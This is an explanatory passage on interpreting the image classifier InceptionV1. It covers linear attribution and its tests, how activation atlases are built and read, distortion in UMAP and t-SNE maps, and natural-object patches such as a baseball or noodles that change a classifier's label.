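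For example, a later unit might output the smaller of two activations, *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, so that it outputs 2 and responds only if both are present. Raising *a* from zero first does nothing, and raising *b* afterwards produces the whole output, so *b* seems to deserve all the credit. If *b* is raised first, the credit seems to belong to *a* instead. This dependence on the order is called path dependence. Linear attribution gives 2 to *a* and 0 to *b*, although removing either would reduce the output to zero.

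Olah and his co-authors thought attribution between adjacent layers was safe because the connection is essentially linear. For layers further apart, they reported that attribution from high-level features to the output was much more consistent than attribution to the input, and they didn't think path dependence dominated. They gave no measurements for this. Even neighbouring blocks of InceptionV1 are not quite adjacent in their sense, because intermediate units lie between them.

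### What tests of attribution found

Two months later, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, tested linear attribution on hidden layers, apparently in the same network, since their count of 5,484 units in the nine blocks matches Lucid's copy of InceptionV1. For 100 photographs, they switched off highly ranked units one at a time and measured how far the top label's logit fell. The fall had a correlation of 0.92 with linear attribution but only 0.07 with activation alone. A semantic dictionary orders units by activation, so its order is almost useless as a guide to what decided the label.

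The test that produced the 0.92 favors linear attribution, as Dhamdhere and his co-authors point out, because switching off one unit is very similar to what the gradient measures. They also trained small classifiers on only the five units that each method ranked highest for a set of classes. Accuracy averaged 57% with linear attribution and 69% with their own method, *conductance*, which adds up gradients along a series of images from a black one to the real photograph. With 20 units, the gap was only about three points. Conductance was slow to compute at the time, but *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) gives an equivalent formula that is much faster to compute.

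Conductance is meant to avoid errors that come from using the gradient at a single point. If a unit's effect on the logit stops growing once its activation reaches 1, then at an activation of 2 the gradient is zero, and the unit gets no credit for the effect it had. If the effect only starts at 1, an activation of 1.1 adds 0.1 to the logit, but linear attribution credits the unit with 1.1.

Other criticisms came from work on pixels. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017), which the article cites, compared two networks with the same weights and predictions. One received pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, with a constant inside the network compensating for the shift. Gradient times input gave them different maps. For example, a pixel of 0.5 with a weight of 2 has an attribution of 1. If the pixel becomes −0.5 and the constant rises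 by 2, the output is still 1 but the attribution is −1.

This objection is weaker for hidden layers. Zero is an arbitrary shade for a pixel, but for a unit it means that the unit did not detect its feature, so it is a reasonable baseline for measuring the unit's contribution.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting from the output, and checked whether the saliency maps changed. With gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after they randomized several blocks of Inception v3, because the outline came from the input, which the method multiplies by the gradient. The signs of the values, however, stopped matching the original map almost immediately.

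In a hidden layer too, strong activations on the puppy could make almost any attribution map puppy-shaped. A plausible shape is therefore poor evidence that the map is right, and the signs deserve more attention. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that some of the failures Adebayo and his co-authors found may come from the tasks they used rather than the methods.

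There is still no agreed test of an explanation's faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes several measures that aren't equivalent, including how far a prediction falls without the top-ranked features and how much of it remains with only those features. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that such measures can rank the same two explanations differently. Suppose either of two units is enough to produce a label. An explanation that names only one of them scores well if the test keeps only that unit, but badly if the test removes only that unit. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) criticizes tests that check whether attributions stay the same when the input changes slightly. Those tests largely ignore changes in the network's output, so they may penalize an attribution method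 for a weakness of the network.

The direction of an effect may be harder to estimate than its size. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) covers 116 features found by sparse autoencoders. In one of its two main comparisons, attribution scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effect of altering a feature, and about −0.05 with its direction. That setting differs greatly from InceptionV1, where Dhamdhere and his co-authors got much better results, so the two studies mostly show that a method needs testing on the network being studied.

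Such a test takes little computation for a single photograph. If the floppy-ear unit has a total attribution of +1.0 to "Labrador retriever", a researcher can set the unit to zero everywhere, run the photograph again and see whether the logit falls by about 1. If the logit barely changes, another floppy-ear unit may be providing the same evidence, which the researcher can check by switching off both.

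## How to make and read an activation atlas

An activation grid shows a model's activations for one photograph, and comparing a million grids one by one would be impractical. An activation atlas combines activation vectors from a million photographs in a single map, with a picture and a class label in each cell.

Activation atlases are also meant to show how units work together. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* compares units to letters and common combinations of units to words. The 26 letters are enough to write anything in English, but seeing which words they form teaches a reader more about what English can express. InceptionV1 rarely uses a unit in isolation, but a catalogue with one page per unit doesn't show which units tend to be active together.

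An atlas includes only combinations of unit activations that occur in real photographs, because there are too many possible combinations to picture them all. Even if each of mixed4c's 512 units could only be on or off, the number of combinations would have 155 digits.

### From a million photographs to one map

To make an atlas of one layer, a researcher has to:

1. Run one million randomly chosen ImageNet training photographs through the network.
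2. Pick one random position in each photograph, away from the edges, and keep the activation vector there. For mixed4c, this gives a million lists of 512 numbers.
3. Use linear attribution to estimate how much each vector raised or lowered every class's logit.
4. Project the vectors onto a flat map with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep similar vectors close together.
5. Draw a grid over the map and average the vectors in each cell.
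6. Optimize a picture for each average.
7. Average the attributions in each cell and label the cell with the class it supports most.

Suppose a cell contains only the vectors (4, 0, 2), (6, 0, 0) and (5, 0, 1), where the numbers stand for wheels, windows and grass. The average is (5, 0, 1), so the picture should be mostly wheels. If the three vectors contributed +2, +1.5 and −0.5 to "sports car" and +0.5, +0.2 and +0.8 to "lawn mower", the averages are 1.0 and 0.5, so the label is "sports car". The label doesn't show that the third vector counted against "sports car", which can happen because a vector's effect on a class depends on the rest of the photograph.

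The article doesn't explain why it uses only one position per photograph. A likely reason is that neighbouring patches overlap, so extra positions would add many near-duplicates.

The projection is the hardest step to check by eye. UMAP links each vector to its nearest neighbours and then looks for a flat arrangement that keeps linked vectors close. An older alternative, t-SNE, turns distances into probabilities. If d_ij is the distance between vectors *i* and *j*, the probability that *i* has *j* as a neighbour is

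p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

where σ_i sets how far the neighbourhood of *i* extends and the sum runs over all the other vectors. On the map, the similarity of two points is proportional to 1/(1 + D_ij²), where D_ij is the distance between them there. The algorithm moves the points until the two sets of values match as well as they can. Vectors that are far apart have a probability close to zero, so exactly how far apart they are hardly matters.

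### A picture that keeps to the target

The pictures in an activation grid maximize the dot product h·v, where v is the target vector and h is the vector that the new image produces. The atlas uses a different objective:

(h·v)^(n+1) / (|h| |v|)^n

This is the dot product multiplied *n* times by the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, let v = (1, 0) mean "wheels and no grass". One candidate image has the vector (3, 4), with a lot of wheel and even more grass. Another has (2, 0), with less wheel and no grass.

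| Objective | h = (3, 4) | h = (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product (n = 0) | 3 | 2 |
| n = 1 | 1.8 | 2 |
| n = 2 | 1.08 | 2 |
| n = 4 | 0.39 | 2 |

The plain dot product is higher for the grassy image because it leaves out everything at right angles to the target. The cosine similarity of (3, 4) to the target is only 3/5, so each time we multiply by it, that image's score falls by 40%. The vector (2, 0) points in the same direction as the target, so its score stays the same.

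*Simple Activation Atlas*, a code notebook that reproduces the method with Lucid, uses n = 4. It also stops the cosine factor from falling below 0.1, presumably because the initial random noise has almost no similarity to the target, and raising such a small cosine to the fourth power would leave the optimizer with almost no gradient.

The notebook also "whitens" the target by multiplying it by the inverse of a matrix that records how strongly the units are active and how they vary together. If two unrelated units have average squared activations of 100 and 1, the target (10, 1) becomes (0.1, 1). The picture will mainly show what excites the second unit, although the first was ten times as active. The atlas article reports that whitening can improve the pictures, for reasons that were not fully understood. A whitened picture should therefore emphasize what is unusual about a cell compared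 with the rest of the layer, not just its most active units.

### Settings that change the atlas

Carter and colleagues generally used a million vectors but found that 100,000 were often enough. A smaller sample loses rare features first. A feature that occurs at one position in 10,000 would appear about 100 times in a million vectors but only about ten times in 100,000. The notebook uses 100,000 and leaves out any cell with ten or fewer vectors, so this feature would probably disappear, either because it fell below the limit or because it shared a cell with something more common.

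In the notebook, UMAP uses each vector's 20 nearest neighbours and compares vectors by direction only, so faint wheels should land in the same place as obvious ones. The notebook also moves the outermost points inwards to the map's border, so a cell at the edge can contain vectors that UMAP had placed far apart.

The notebook doesn't fix UMAP's random seed either, so two runs can produce different maps. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) shows UMAP runs on another dataset that used identical settings but gave different layouts, some with visual artifacts. Anyone drawing a conclusion from the layout should make several maps and check which features recur. The article describes t-SNE as an equally reasonable choice for the projection, though it can give a different map.

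Choosing the cell size is like choosing the bar width in a histogram. The notebook's 20 × 20 grid would have 250 vectors per cell if they were spread evenly. With larger cells, an average is more likely to hide a minority feature. If 95 vectors in a cell are (4, 0) and five are (0, 4), the average is (3.8, 0.2), and the picture will show almost nothing of the second unit. An even split would give (2, 2), which looks like a combination of two features even though no photograph produced that combination. Smaller cells reduce both problems but contain fewer vectors, so more cells fall below the notebook's minimum. Some of the article's interactive views use smaller cells as the reader zooms in.

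Carter and colleagues used a grid to form the groups. They also tried k-means, a version of it for directions, and DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions, but rejected all three because the pictures seemed worse and harder to interpret. A grid is also easier to zoom, since a cell can be split into smaller cells without moving anything else. Its drawback is that vectors in the same cell of a flat map may not be close together in the original space, whereas k-means places each average at the centre of a group of vectors that are.

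This was a sensible choice for an interface, but it makes the clarity of the pictures weaker evidence about the network. When OpenAI announced the atlases, it wrote that they had worked better than expected and seemed to suggest strongly that "neural network activations can be meaningful to humans". The researchers had chosen a method partly because its pictures were easy to interpret, so that choice explains some of the clarity. It can't explain all of it, because a grid over random vectors wouldn't produce separate regions of fur, fruit and text.

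An atlas generally takes a few minutes to a few hours to make. With the notebook's settings, it needs at most 400 pictures with 512 optimization steps each, or about 205,000 steps in total. A catalogue of InceptionV1 with one picture per unit needs about 70 times as many steps at the settings published in 2017.

### Reading the map of mixed4c

The pictures in the top left of the article's mixed4c atlas resemble animal heads. They show eyes, fur and noses of mammals in general, not of particular species. Further down, the pictures show kinds of fur and the backs of four-legged animals, then legs and feet on various kinds of ground, and then ground with no animals. Sand and rock gradually give way to beaches and water. The other side of the map has a region of text, with people above it and round food and fruit to the left of the people.

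| Region | Some classes it supports |
|---|---|
| Bare ground | sandbar, doormat, ant |
| Water | lakeside, hippopotamus, starfish, stingray |
| Text | menu, web site, book jacket |
| People | hammer, flute, bow tie, basketball |
| Fruit | lemon, orange, fig |

A label names the class that a cell supports most, which may be something the picture doesn't show. Some cells in the water region are labelled "hippopotamus" although no hippopotamus is visible, because people photograph hippopotamuses in water, which makes water evidence for that class. Lakes and oceans are also mixed together at this stage, so "hippopotamus" appears near "starfish". ImageNet has few classes for kinds of people, so the cells that show people support classes for things that people use, wear or do. The skin colour in these pictures is quite uniform, and Carter and colleagues suspected that the training photographs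 were the cause.

The labels are much less useful in early layers. A texture without its context has little effect on any class, so the average attributions are small and the top class is fairly arbitrary. Some labels in mixed4c are unreliable for the same reason.

The article traces several paths across the map. Along one, fruit changes in size and number, and along another, a single person gradually becomes a crowd. A third leads from water to beaches and rocky cliffs. In the plant region, some leaves are more blurred than others. The article suggests that the network could use blur to judge size, since a close-up of an insect is more likely to have a blurred background than a photograph of a monkey.

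### Cabbage, sandbars and fireboats

A reader can follow one class through the network by comparing atlases of different layers. For "cabbage", the pictures in mixed3b are very unspecific. In mixed4c they clearly show leaves, but the leaves could belong to any plant. By mixed5b the leaves curve into round heads, like a cabbage's. The pictures in later layers also show more of the object, as expected, since those layers respond to larger patches of the image.

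The class "sandbar" shows two concepts combining from one layer to a later one. In mixed4c, sand and water are in separate cells, and both strongly support the class. In mixed5b, they appear together in one picture. Google's post announcing the method, also called *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, says new concepts seem to appear from combinations of old ones.

That is plausible, but the picture alone doesn't establish it. If a cell in mixed5b contained some vectors for sand and others for water, their average would look like a combination too. A researcher could check by visualizing a few of the cell's vectors separately. If most of them show both sand and water, the combination is in the network and not just in the average. Even then, part of the reason may be that a patch in mixed5b covers more of the scene and is more likely to include both.

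For "fireboat", cells are more opaque the more they support the class, and cells that contribute little or count against it are transparent. In mixed4d, where the contributions are only approximate, the visible regions show windows, cranes and water, which are parts of a fireboat scene that later layers can combine.

The window region supports "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat". If a cell adds 1.0 to "fireboat" and 1.5 to "streetcar", the ordinary atlas labels it "streetcar", and a reader looking only for cells labelled "fireboat" would miss it. Since both classes have windows, the network needs something else to distinguish them. The article points to the backgrounds, which are water for fireboats and buildings for streetcars. It says these examples were picked by hand, so they don't show how often two classes can be told apart this neatly.

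The whole map also appears to change from layer to layer. Mixed4a has a vague region of mammals. In mixed4b, animals and people are separate, with some fruit and food between them. From mixed4c to mixed4e, the regions separate further into "peninsulas" (the article's term). However, the article includes no measurements of this separation in the original space, and research on UMAP and t-SNE gives reasons to be careful when interpreting the shapes of such maps.

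### What distances on the map mean

Carter and colleagues warn that they drew their paths on the finished map and don't know what route those paths take through the original space. Neighbouring cells can have very different average vectors. You can check a path by calculating the cosine similarity between each pair of consecutive cells along it. If the values from water to cliffs were 0.95, 0.94, 0.41 and 0.93, the third step would be a jump that the smooth line on the map doesn't show.

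Biologists use the same algorithms to map cells by gene activity, and they disagree about how far to trust the maps. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argued that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably causes severe distortion and makes the maps counterproductive for exploring data. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, agreed that the maps don't preserve distances. But when they measured how well the maps preserved neighbours and classes, they found them potentially informative.

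This suggests that the contents of an atlas region are more trustworthy than its position. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) also cautions that the relative positions and sizes of clusters may not match those in the original space. For instance, the placement of fruit between animals and people in mixed4b is poor evidence that the network represents fruit as intermediate between them.

A large dataset doesn't solve the problem. *scBubbletree* examines maps of 1.3 million mouse brain cells, about as many points as in a large atlas. Pairs of cells that were equally far apart on the map had widely varying distances in a 20-dimensional version of the data. According to *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, UMAP and t-SNE can also exaggerate differences between clusters and suggest gradual progressions that don't exist. The path from water to cliffs may be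 one of these false progressions.

One reason gaps on a t-SNE map are hard to interpret is that adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves the result unchanged, as *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows. In the formula for p(j|i), this multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by exp(−C / 2σ_i²), which cancels out. Suppose squared distances are 1 within a group and 4 between groups, so members of the other group are twice as far away as members of the same group. If C is 100, the squared distances become 101 and 104, and members of the other group are only about 1.5% further away. Both datasets can produce the same map with the same clear gap.

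Bergam and colleagues' altered datasets keep every vector's neighbours in the same order, so this result is compatible with what Lause and colleagues found. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* adds that the usual distance-based score for clusters may not reliably show whether clusters exist, because these algorithms work with neighbourhoods instead of raw distances. But Bergam and colleagues cite a 2026 proof that any map with a small fixed number of dimensions also misrepresents neighbourhoods for almost all datasets.

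They also prove that t-SNE can't place one point far away from all the others, however unusual it is. In their experiments, outliers often ended up inside ordinary clusters. In an atlas, a very unusual vector could therefore share a cell with common ones, and the average would hide it.

There is some direct evidence of distortion for mixed4c. *TopoAct* (Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2019) took one activation vector from each of 300,000 images and grouped them without first flattening them. It divided the vectors into 70 overlapping ranges by magnitude, looked for clusters within each range, and linked clusters that shared vectors, forming a network that can branch.

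One cluster of 381 vectors came mainly from photographs labelled "rugby ball", "Indian elephant" and "wig". Two branches led away from it, one with animals' legs and the other with human faces. The mixture made sense because the rugby players and elephants had both legs and faces, and people were wearing the wigs. On UMAP and t-SNE maps of the same layer, the vectors from these branches were scattered throughout.

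To check that the branches weren't an artifact of their method, Rathore and colleagues compared the vectors with about 86,000 others from the same part of the original space and found that they formed distinct clusters. But their method depends on magnitude, which the notebook's version of UMAP ignores, so the two methods measure similarity differently. An atlas may correctly place vectors with similar directions near each other but miss a structure that depends on magnitude.

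### Combinations, layers and models

The atlas is meant to show combinations of units, but it doesn't show how they combine. A picture of windows above wheels could come from one car unit or from several units for the parts, and the atlas doesn't distinguish these cases. Readers also can't add one cell to another and see the result, or find combinations that never occurred in the sample.

Two dimensions also can't show all the connections between cells. A vector for a white dog on snow has something in common with vectors for other dogs, other white things and other snowy scenes, but it can't be next to all of them. Carter and colleagues thought that matrix factorization, which *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses to find groups of units, might help recover some of this structure, but they didn't know how.

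The choice of photographs also limits an atlas. The network may be able to respond to things that ImageNet lacks, and these won't appear on the map. But someone could also use an atlas to summarize an unfamiliar collection of photographs by running the collection through the network. The atlas would have larger cells where many patches resemble each other.

UMAP arranges each layer separately, so fruit might be at the top of one atlas and the bottom of the next, and readers have to find it again each time. The article describes this as a serious limitation for comparing models, because atlases of slightly different networks can look completely different.

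*Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a partial solution to the problem of comparing maps of different layers. The method uses the same test images in every layer and starts every map from the same arrangement of points. It then shifts, scales, reflects and rotates each finished map to fit the previous one as closely as possible. This works because each point represents the same image in every layer. It would be harder for an atlas, where each point represents a patch of an image, because mixed4c has 196 positions per image and mixed5b has only 49, so their patches don't match one to one.

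### Later atlases

Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019) tested the letters-and-words comparison in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*. They trained two small networks to recognize handwritten digits, one with 20 units in its second-to-last layer and the other with 2,048. Both were 99.0% accurate. The images that single units responded to looked somewhat like digits in the narrow network but were unreadable in the wide one.

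The wide network's atlas was readable and more detailed than the narrow network's. It separated 4s with a closed top from other 4s, and 7s with a crossbar from plain ones. With small colour photographs, a wide network's atlas separated cars by colour and horses by the direction they faced. In these networks, an atlas could show information that a catalogue of units would have missed.

The extra detail was also useful for learning new tasks. Gilboa and Gur-Ari trained networks on one task, such as detecting how far a digit had been shifted sideways, and then retrained only the last layer on another, such as naming the digit. Wide networks did much better on the second task even when width made no difference on the first. The networks they tested were far smaller than InceptionV1, though, and InceptionV1 has unusually readable units.

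*DORA* (2022) adapts the atlas to map units instead of activation vectors. Its map of the 1,000 output units of ResNet18 contains clusters of units with related meanings.

An atlas can also describe a single unit. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, studied what inhibits a unit as well as what excites it. They took 100,000 ImageNet photographs and selected the 10,000 in which units from an earlier layer had the strongest combined effects on the unit, positive or negative. They then mapped the attributions with UMAP, averaged them by cell and made pictures as in an ordinary atlas. The border of each picture shows how strongly that picture activates the unit.

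In such a map for unit 3b:9, coarse patterns inhibit the unit. The cells where both excitation and inhibition occur are the most informative, because the unit would respond strongly to those images without the inhibition. The top photographs on a catalogue page can't show this inhibition, since they include only images the unit responds to.

In the most recent example, *Class visualizations and activation atlases for computational pathology*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) made atlases of UNI, a vision transformer for images of stained tissue. The transformer has one vector that summarizes each image, so they didn't need to choose a random position. They used layer 14 of 24 because earlier layers mostly represented simple patterns and later ones were more fragmented.

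They make each picture by minimizing the squared distance between the target and the new image's vector, so the vector's strength matters as well as its direction. For the target (1, 0), the candidate (3, 4) has a squared distance of 20 and (2, 0) has a squared distance of 1. The new objective therefore ranks (2, 0) above (3, 4), as the atlas article's does, but it would rank (1, 0) above both.

Gustav and colleagues wanted to see gradual transitions, so they chose t-SNE over UMAP, which left compact clusters with large gaps. The transitions on their maps are therefore partly a result of that choice. They warn against treating distances or boundaries on the map as measurements.

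They also tested whether experts agree about what the cells show, which the 2019 article had not done. Four pathologists independently labelled the pictures in a 10 × 10 atlas with one of nine tissue types or "uncertain". Their agreement score was 0.58, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two pathologists would agree on 20% of cells by chance, for example, this score would mean they agreed on about 66%. Labels calculated from attribution matched the pathologists' labels about as well as the pathologists' labels matched each other. For atlases of different cancers, agreement generally fell as the categories became finer, and the pathologists also found those cancers harder to tell apart in real tissue images.

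## From an atlas to an image patch that changes the label

An atlas of a whole layer mixes evidence for all 1,000 classes, and most of its cells have little to do with any given class. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* therefore introduces the *class activation atlas*, which maps only the activation vectors that support a chosen class. Some of these maps include images that seem out of place, such as a baseball among the evidence for "great white shark". Carter and colleagues pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale to see whether InceptionV1 would label the whale a shark, and it did.

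### Two filters

Apart from the filtering, the method is nearly the same as for an ordinary atlas. Carter and colleagues generally got better results with t-SNE than with UMAP, and suspected the reason was that the filtered data are much sparser.

They filtered the vectors in two ways. The first kept a vector only if it supported the chosen class more than any other. The second kept every vector with a large attribution to the class, even if it supported another class more. The made-up numbers below show the difference for "snorkel", counting an attribution of 1.0 or more as large.

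| What the vector shows | Attribution to "snorkel" | Highest attribution to another class | Filter by strongest class | Filter by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue water | +0.4 | +0.3 | keep | drop |
| Diving mask | +2.5 | +1.8 | keep | keep |
| Fish | +1.5 | +2.2 | drop | keep |
| Dog fur | −0.1 | +3.0 | drop | drop |

Filtering by strongest class keeps backgrounds, which have small effects but mostly support the chosen class. In the article's atlas for "snorkel", this filter leaves ocean, underwater scenes and colourful masks. Filtering by size of effect adds things that often accompany snorkellers, such as fish. The baseball in the shark atlas supports the classes for all sorts of balls, especially "baseball", so filtering by strongest class would probably have removed it.

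Most of what these atlases show is unsurprising. Google's announcement of *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* includes one for "red fox" that shows pointed ears, white snouts surrounded by red fur, and woods or snow. The one for "ibex" shows horns, brown fur and rocky hillsides. A baseball is easy to notice among such features, but a mistake that looked more like the class would be much easier to miss.

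### Three objects that don't belong

To find what separates two similar classes, Carter and colleagues show both in one view. A vector's horizontal position is its attribution to one class minus its attribution to the other, so vectors that support both classes equally are in the middle. The vertical position comes from t-SNE, which places similar vectors at similar heights.

In the view for "snorkel" and "scuba diver", the snorkel side has clear tubes and bird-like creatures. The scuba side has shark-like creatures and something round, shiny and metallic, which also strongly supports the label "steam locomotive". When Carter and colleagues added a locomotive to a photograph of a snorkeller, the top label became "scuba diver". They think the network uses its locomotive detectors to recognize air tanks. They use the term "multi-use" features for detectors like these, which respond to very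 different things that look alike.

They explain the baseball similarly. The red stitching on the white ball resembles a shark's white teeth and pink mouth, and one detector seems to respond to both. Adding a small baseball to the image changed the label from "grey whale" to "great white shark", but a larger one changed it to "baseball".

An object can add more to the logit for "baseball" than to the logit for "great white shark" and still produce the shark label. In a made-up example, a small ball adds 3 to the shark's logit and 7 to the baseball's, and a large ball adds twice as much to each.

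| Class | No ball | Small ball | Large ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey whale | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Great white shark | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| Baseball | 1 | 8 | 15 |

"Great white shark" starts with a score close to that of "grey whale" because the photograph already shows a large grey animal in water. A little extra evidence is enough to put it first, while "baseball" would need much more. So a patch of this kind should work best when the target class is already a close competitor, and later experiments found that it did.

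The third pair is "frying pan" and "wok". According to OpenAI, much of the comparison is as expected, with squarish frying pans and rounder, deeper woks. But the wok side also has noodles, which strongly support "carbonara". Adding noodles to a photograph of a frying pan lowered the original label's score less than the patches in the other two examples did. The noodles were also closer to the middle of the view, so their attributions to the two classes differed less.

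Carter and colleagues suspect that the network associates noodles with woks because its training set has more photographs of woks with noodles than of frying pans with noodles, not because it mistakes noodles for part of a wok. If so, the network has learned a correlation that holds in its training photographs and improves its score on them, although noodles don't make a pan a wok. OpenAI found this example particularly interesting because it resembles the errors behind unfair or biased decisions, where a model relies on something that correlates with the right answer but doesn't cause it.

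### Ten patches on thousands of photographs

To measure how often the patches work, Ludwig Schubert tested ten of them, including the three above, each on 1,000 ImageNet training photographs of the class it was meant to disguise. On average, the patches changed the label to the target class in about two out of five photographs. With each patch at its most effective size and in its best corner, the rate was about one in two.

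OpenAI reports that the noodles worked 45% of the time and some patches based on multi-use features worked up to 93% of the time. It doesn't say whether these rates are for the best placement. If they aren't, the noodles were slightly better than the average patch, despite their weak effect in the published example.

A patch also covers part of the photograph, which could lower the original class's score whatever the patch shows. To check for this, the article compares each patch with a patch of random noise. This control rules out the covering itself as the explanation, but it doesn't show that the stitching is what matters about the baseball. A plain white ball and a baseball with the stitching painted out would test that. An unrelated object, such as a lemon, would test whether any solid object in the water has the same effect.

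The rate of one in two is higher partly because it uses the best corner. If each corner worked on 40% of photographs and the corners were independent, at least one would work on 87% (1 − 0.6⁴), far more than the actual figure. Either the corners tend to succeed and fail on the same photographs, or the researchers chose the best corner once for each patch rather than for each photograph. The article's wording allows both readings. Two in five is the better figure for judging how stray objects affect the network's labels, since stray objects aren't placed where they have the most effect.

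The use of training photographs probably matters less than the choice of patches, and may even have made the patches look weaker. A network tends to be more confident about photographs it learned from, so a patch must change its output more to change the label. The researchers picked objects that looked promising in the atlas, so the average doesn't apply to every object that appears in an atlas. They also say that some comparisons reveal no such patches, that some pictures suggest objects that have no effect, and that they tested only one model.

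### Patches that a computer optimizes

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, had already shown that a small picture can take over a classifier's output. Nobody has to understand the network to make one. The computer chooses the patch p that maximizes the average of

log P(target class | photograph x with p at location l, after transformation t)

over many photographs, locations, rotations and sizes. Because the average covers all of these, the patch has to work almost anywhere. In one demonstration, the network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence. After the researchers placed a printed sticker next to the banana, the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence.

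Carter and colleagues say that optimized patches are far more effective and much more reliable than their own. Brown and colleagues tested optimized patches at random locations on 400 photographs for each patch size, which is a stricter test than choosing the best corner. As a control, they pasted in a photograph of a real toaster, which did relatively poorly. They attribute their patches' success to the rule of one label per image, because the network has to learn which thing is most prominent and the optimizer can make a patch more prominent than any real object.

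The atlas is a poor choice for someone who only wants to fool a classifier, but it adds an explanation that people can understand and test. Finding that noodles push the classifier towards the label "wok" suggests a particular gap in the training data, whereas it is very hard to explain what a swirl of optimized colours shows about the network. Adding an object to an image is also a stronger test of the atlas than asking whether its pictures look meaningful, because the researchers had to predict the object's effect from the atlas and could have been wrong.

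### Copy-and-paste examples from descriptions of units

An atlas isn't the only way to find such objects. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, started from automatic descriptions of units in a ResNet-18 trained to recognize scenes. A description can combine several labels with "and", "or" and "not", such as "water or river, and not blue". Like the labelling method that called 3b:372 a "cat" detector, the program compares a unit's active pixels with those that people have marked:

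overlap score = pixels in both / pixels in either

Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels and "water" covers 300, with 80 in common. The score is 80/320, or 0.25. If "water and not blue" covers 120 pixels and shares 75 with the unit, the score rises to 75/145, or about 0.52. Real scores were much lower, averaging 0.059 for single labels and 0.099 for descriptions with up to ten labels. Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 31% responded to some unrelated things.

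They then looked for units with a large weight to a class and a description that didn't fit it. One unit that supports "clean room" also detects ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the label from "corridor" to "clean room". Another supports "swimming hole" and responds to water that isn't blue. Colouring the water blue, without pasting anything in, changed the label to "grotto". The size of a pasted picture mattered, as it did with the baseball, and the original label remained if the picture was too small. The igloo worked fairly reliably at other sizes and positions, but an example meant to change "street" to "fire escape" was less reliable.

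Mu and Andreas tried the same images on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, all trained on the same collection of scenes. The blue water misled many of the networks, so Mu and Andreas suspect a bias in the training data. The igloo didn't work across the networks, which suggests a quirk of the ResNet-18. The same kind of comparison could help separate the atlas article's two explanations. If the noodles reflect a bias in ImageNet, they should mislead other networks trained on ImageNet. A detector shared between stitching and teeth might be peculiar to InceptionV1, although other networks could also confuse two things that look alike.

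### Searching without a person

The atlas and the descriptions of units both depend on a person noticing something odd. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated the search and called their method SNAFUE. To find objects that make a ResNet18 mistake class A for class B, it works as follows:

1. Use an image generator to make optimized patches that turn A into B.
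2. Run these patches and 265,457 natural images through the network and record the activations in its second-to-last layer.
3. Select the 300 natural images whose activations are most similar to those of any optimized patch, leaving out any image that the network already considers a plausible example of B.
4. Paste each of the 300 at random locations into 50 photographs of A and keep the ten that raise the network's confidence in B the most.

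The optimized patches guide the program's search, and the natural images give people something they can name. Many of the results are easy to describe. For instance, cats make the network mistake envelopes for cartons, and young children make it mistake tandem bicycles for tricycles. Casper and colleagues attribute these mistakes to biases in the data. They think others come from the network treating different things as equivalent, as when black and white birds make it label something else a killer whale. Carter and colleagues proposed much the same two causes.

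The search found working patches for all nine earlier copy-and-paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that Casper and his co-authors knew of, including three from the atlas article. In most cases the objects were similar to the originals. This is some evidence that the weaknesses aren't confined to InceptionV1, but the program was free to use any object that worked. A more direct test would have been to show the ResNet18 photographs with the original ten patches pasted in.

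The researchers then ran 5,000 searches, pairing each of the 1,000 classes with the five that the network most often confused it with. They counted a patch as successful if it raised the share of photographs labelled as the target class by at least 50 percentage points. Of the 50,000 patches, 6.9% succeeded. As a control, they cut pieces from the centre of real photographs of the target class, and 10.4% of those succeeded. Pasting in part of a tricycle is therefore usually a better way to get the label "tricycle" than using a patch from the search, but the effect of pasting in a child reveals more about the network because it is unexpected.

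Changing the label to an unrelated class was much harder. In 100 searches for objects that would turn clothing into vehicles or other traffic-related things, only one patch in 1,000 met the same standard. Optimized patches still usually worked. This fits the baseball example, because an ordinary object can rarely raise a logit that starts far behind by as much as an optimized patch can. Still, 54% of the natural patches worked on at least one of the 50 photographs, so a single success is weak evidence of a general flaw.

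The search can only find objects in its collection, and sometimes it picks ones that simply resemble the target class, such as African elephants to change a hippopotamus image's label to "Indian elephant". Some sets of patches also have several things in common, such as brown animals, noses and green grass, and it is unclear which of them matters.

### Can people find a flaw that someone has planted?

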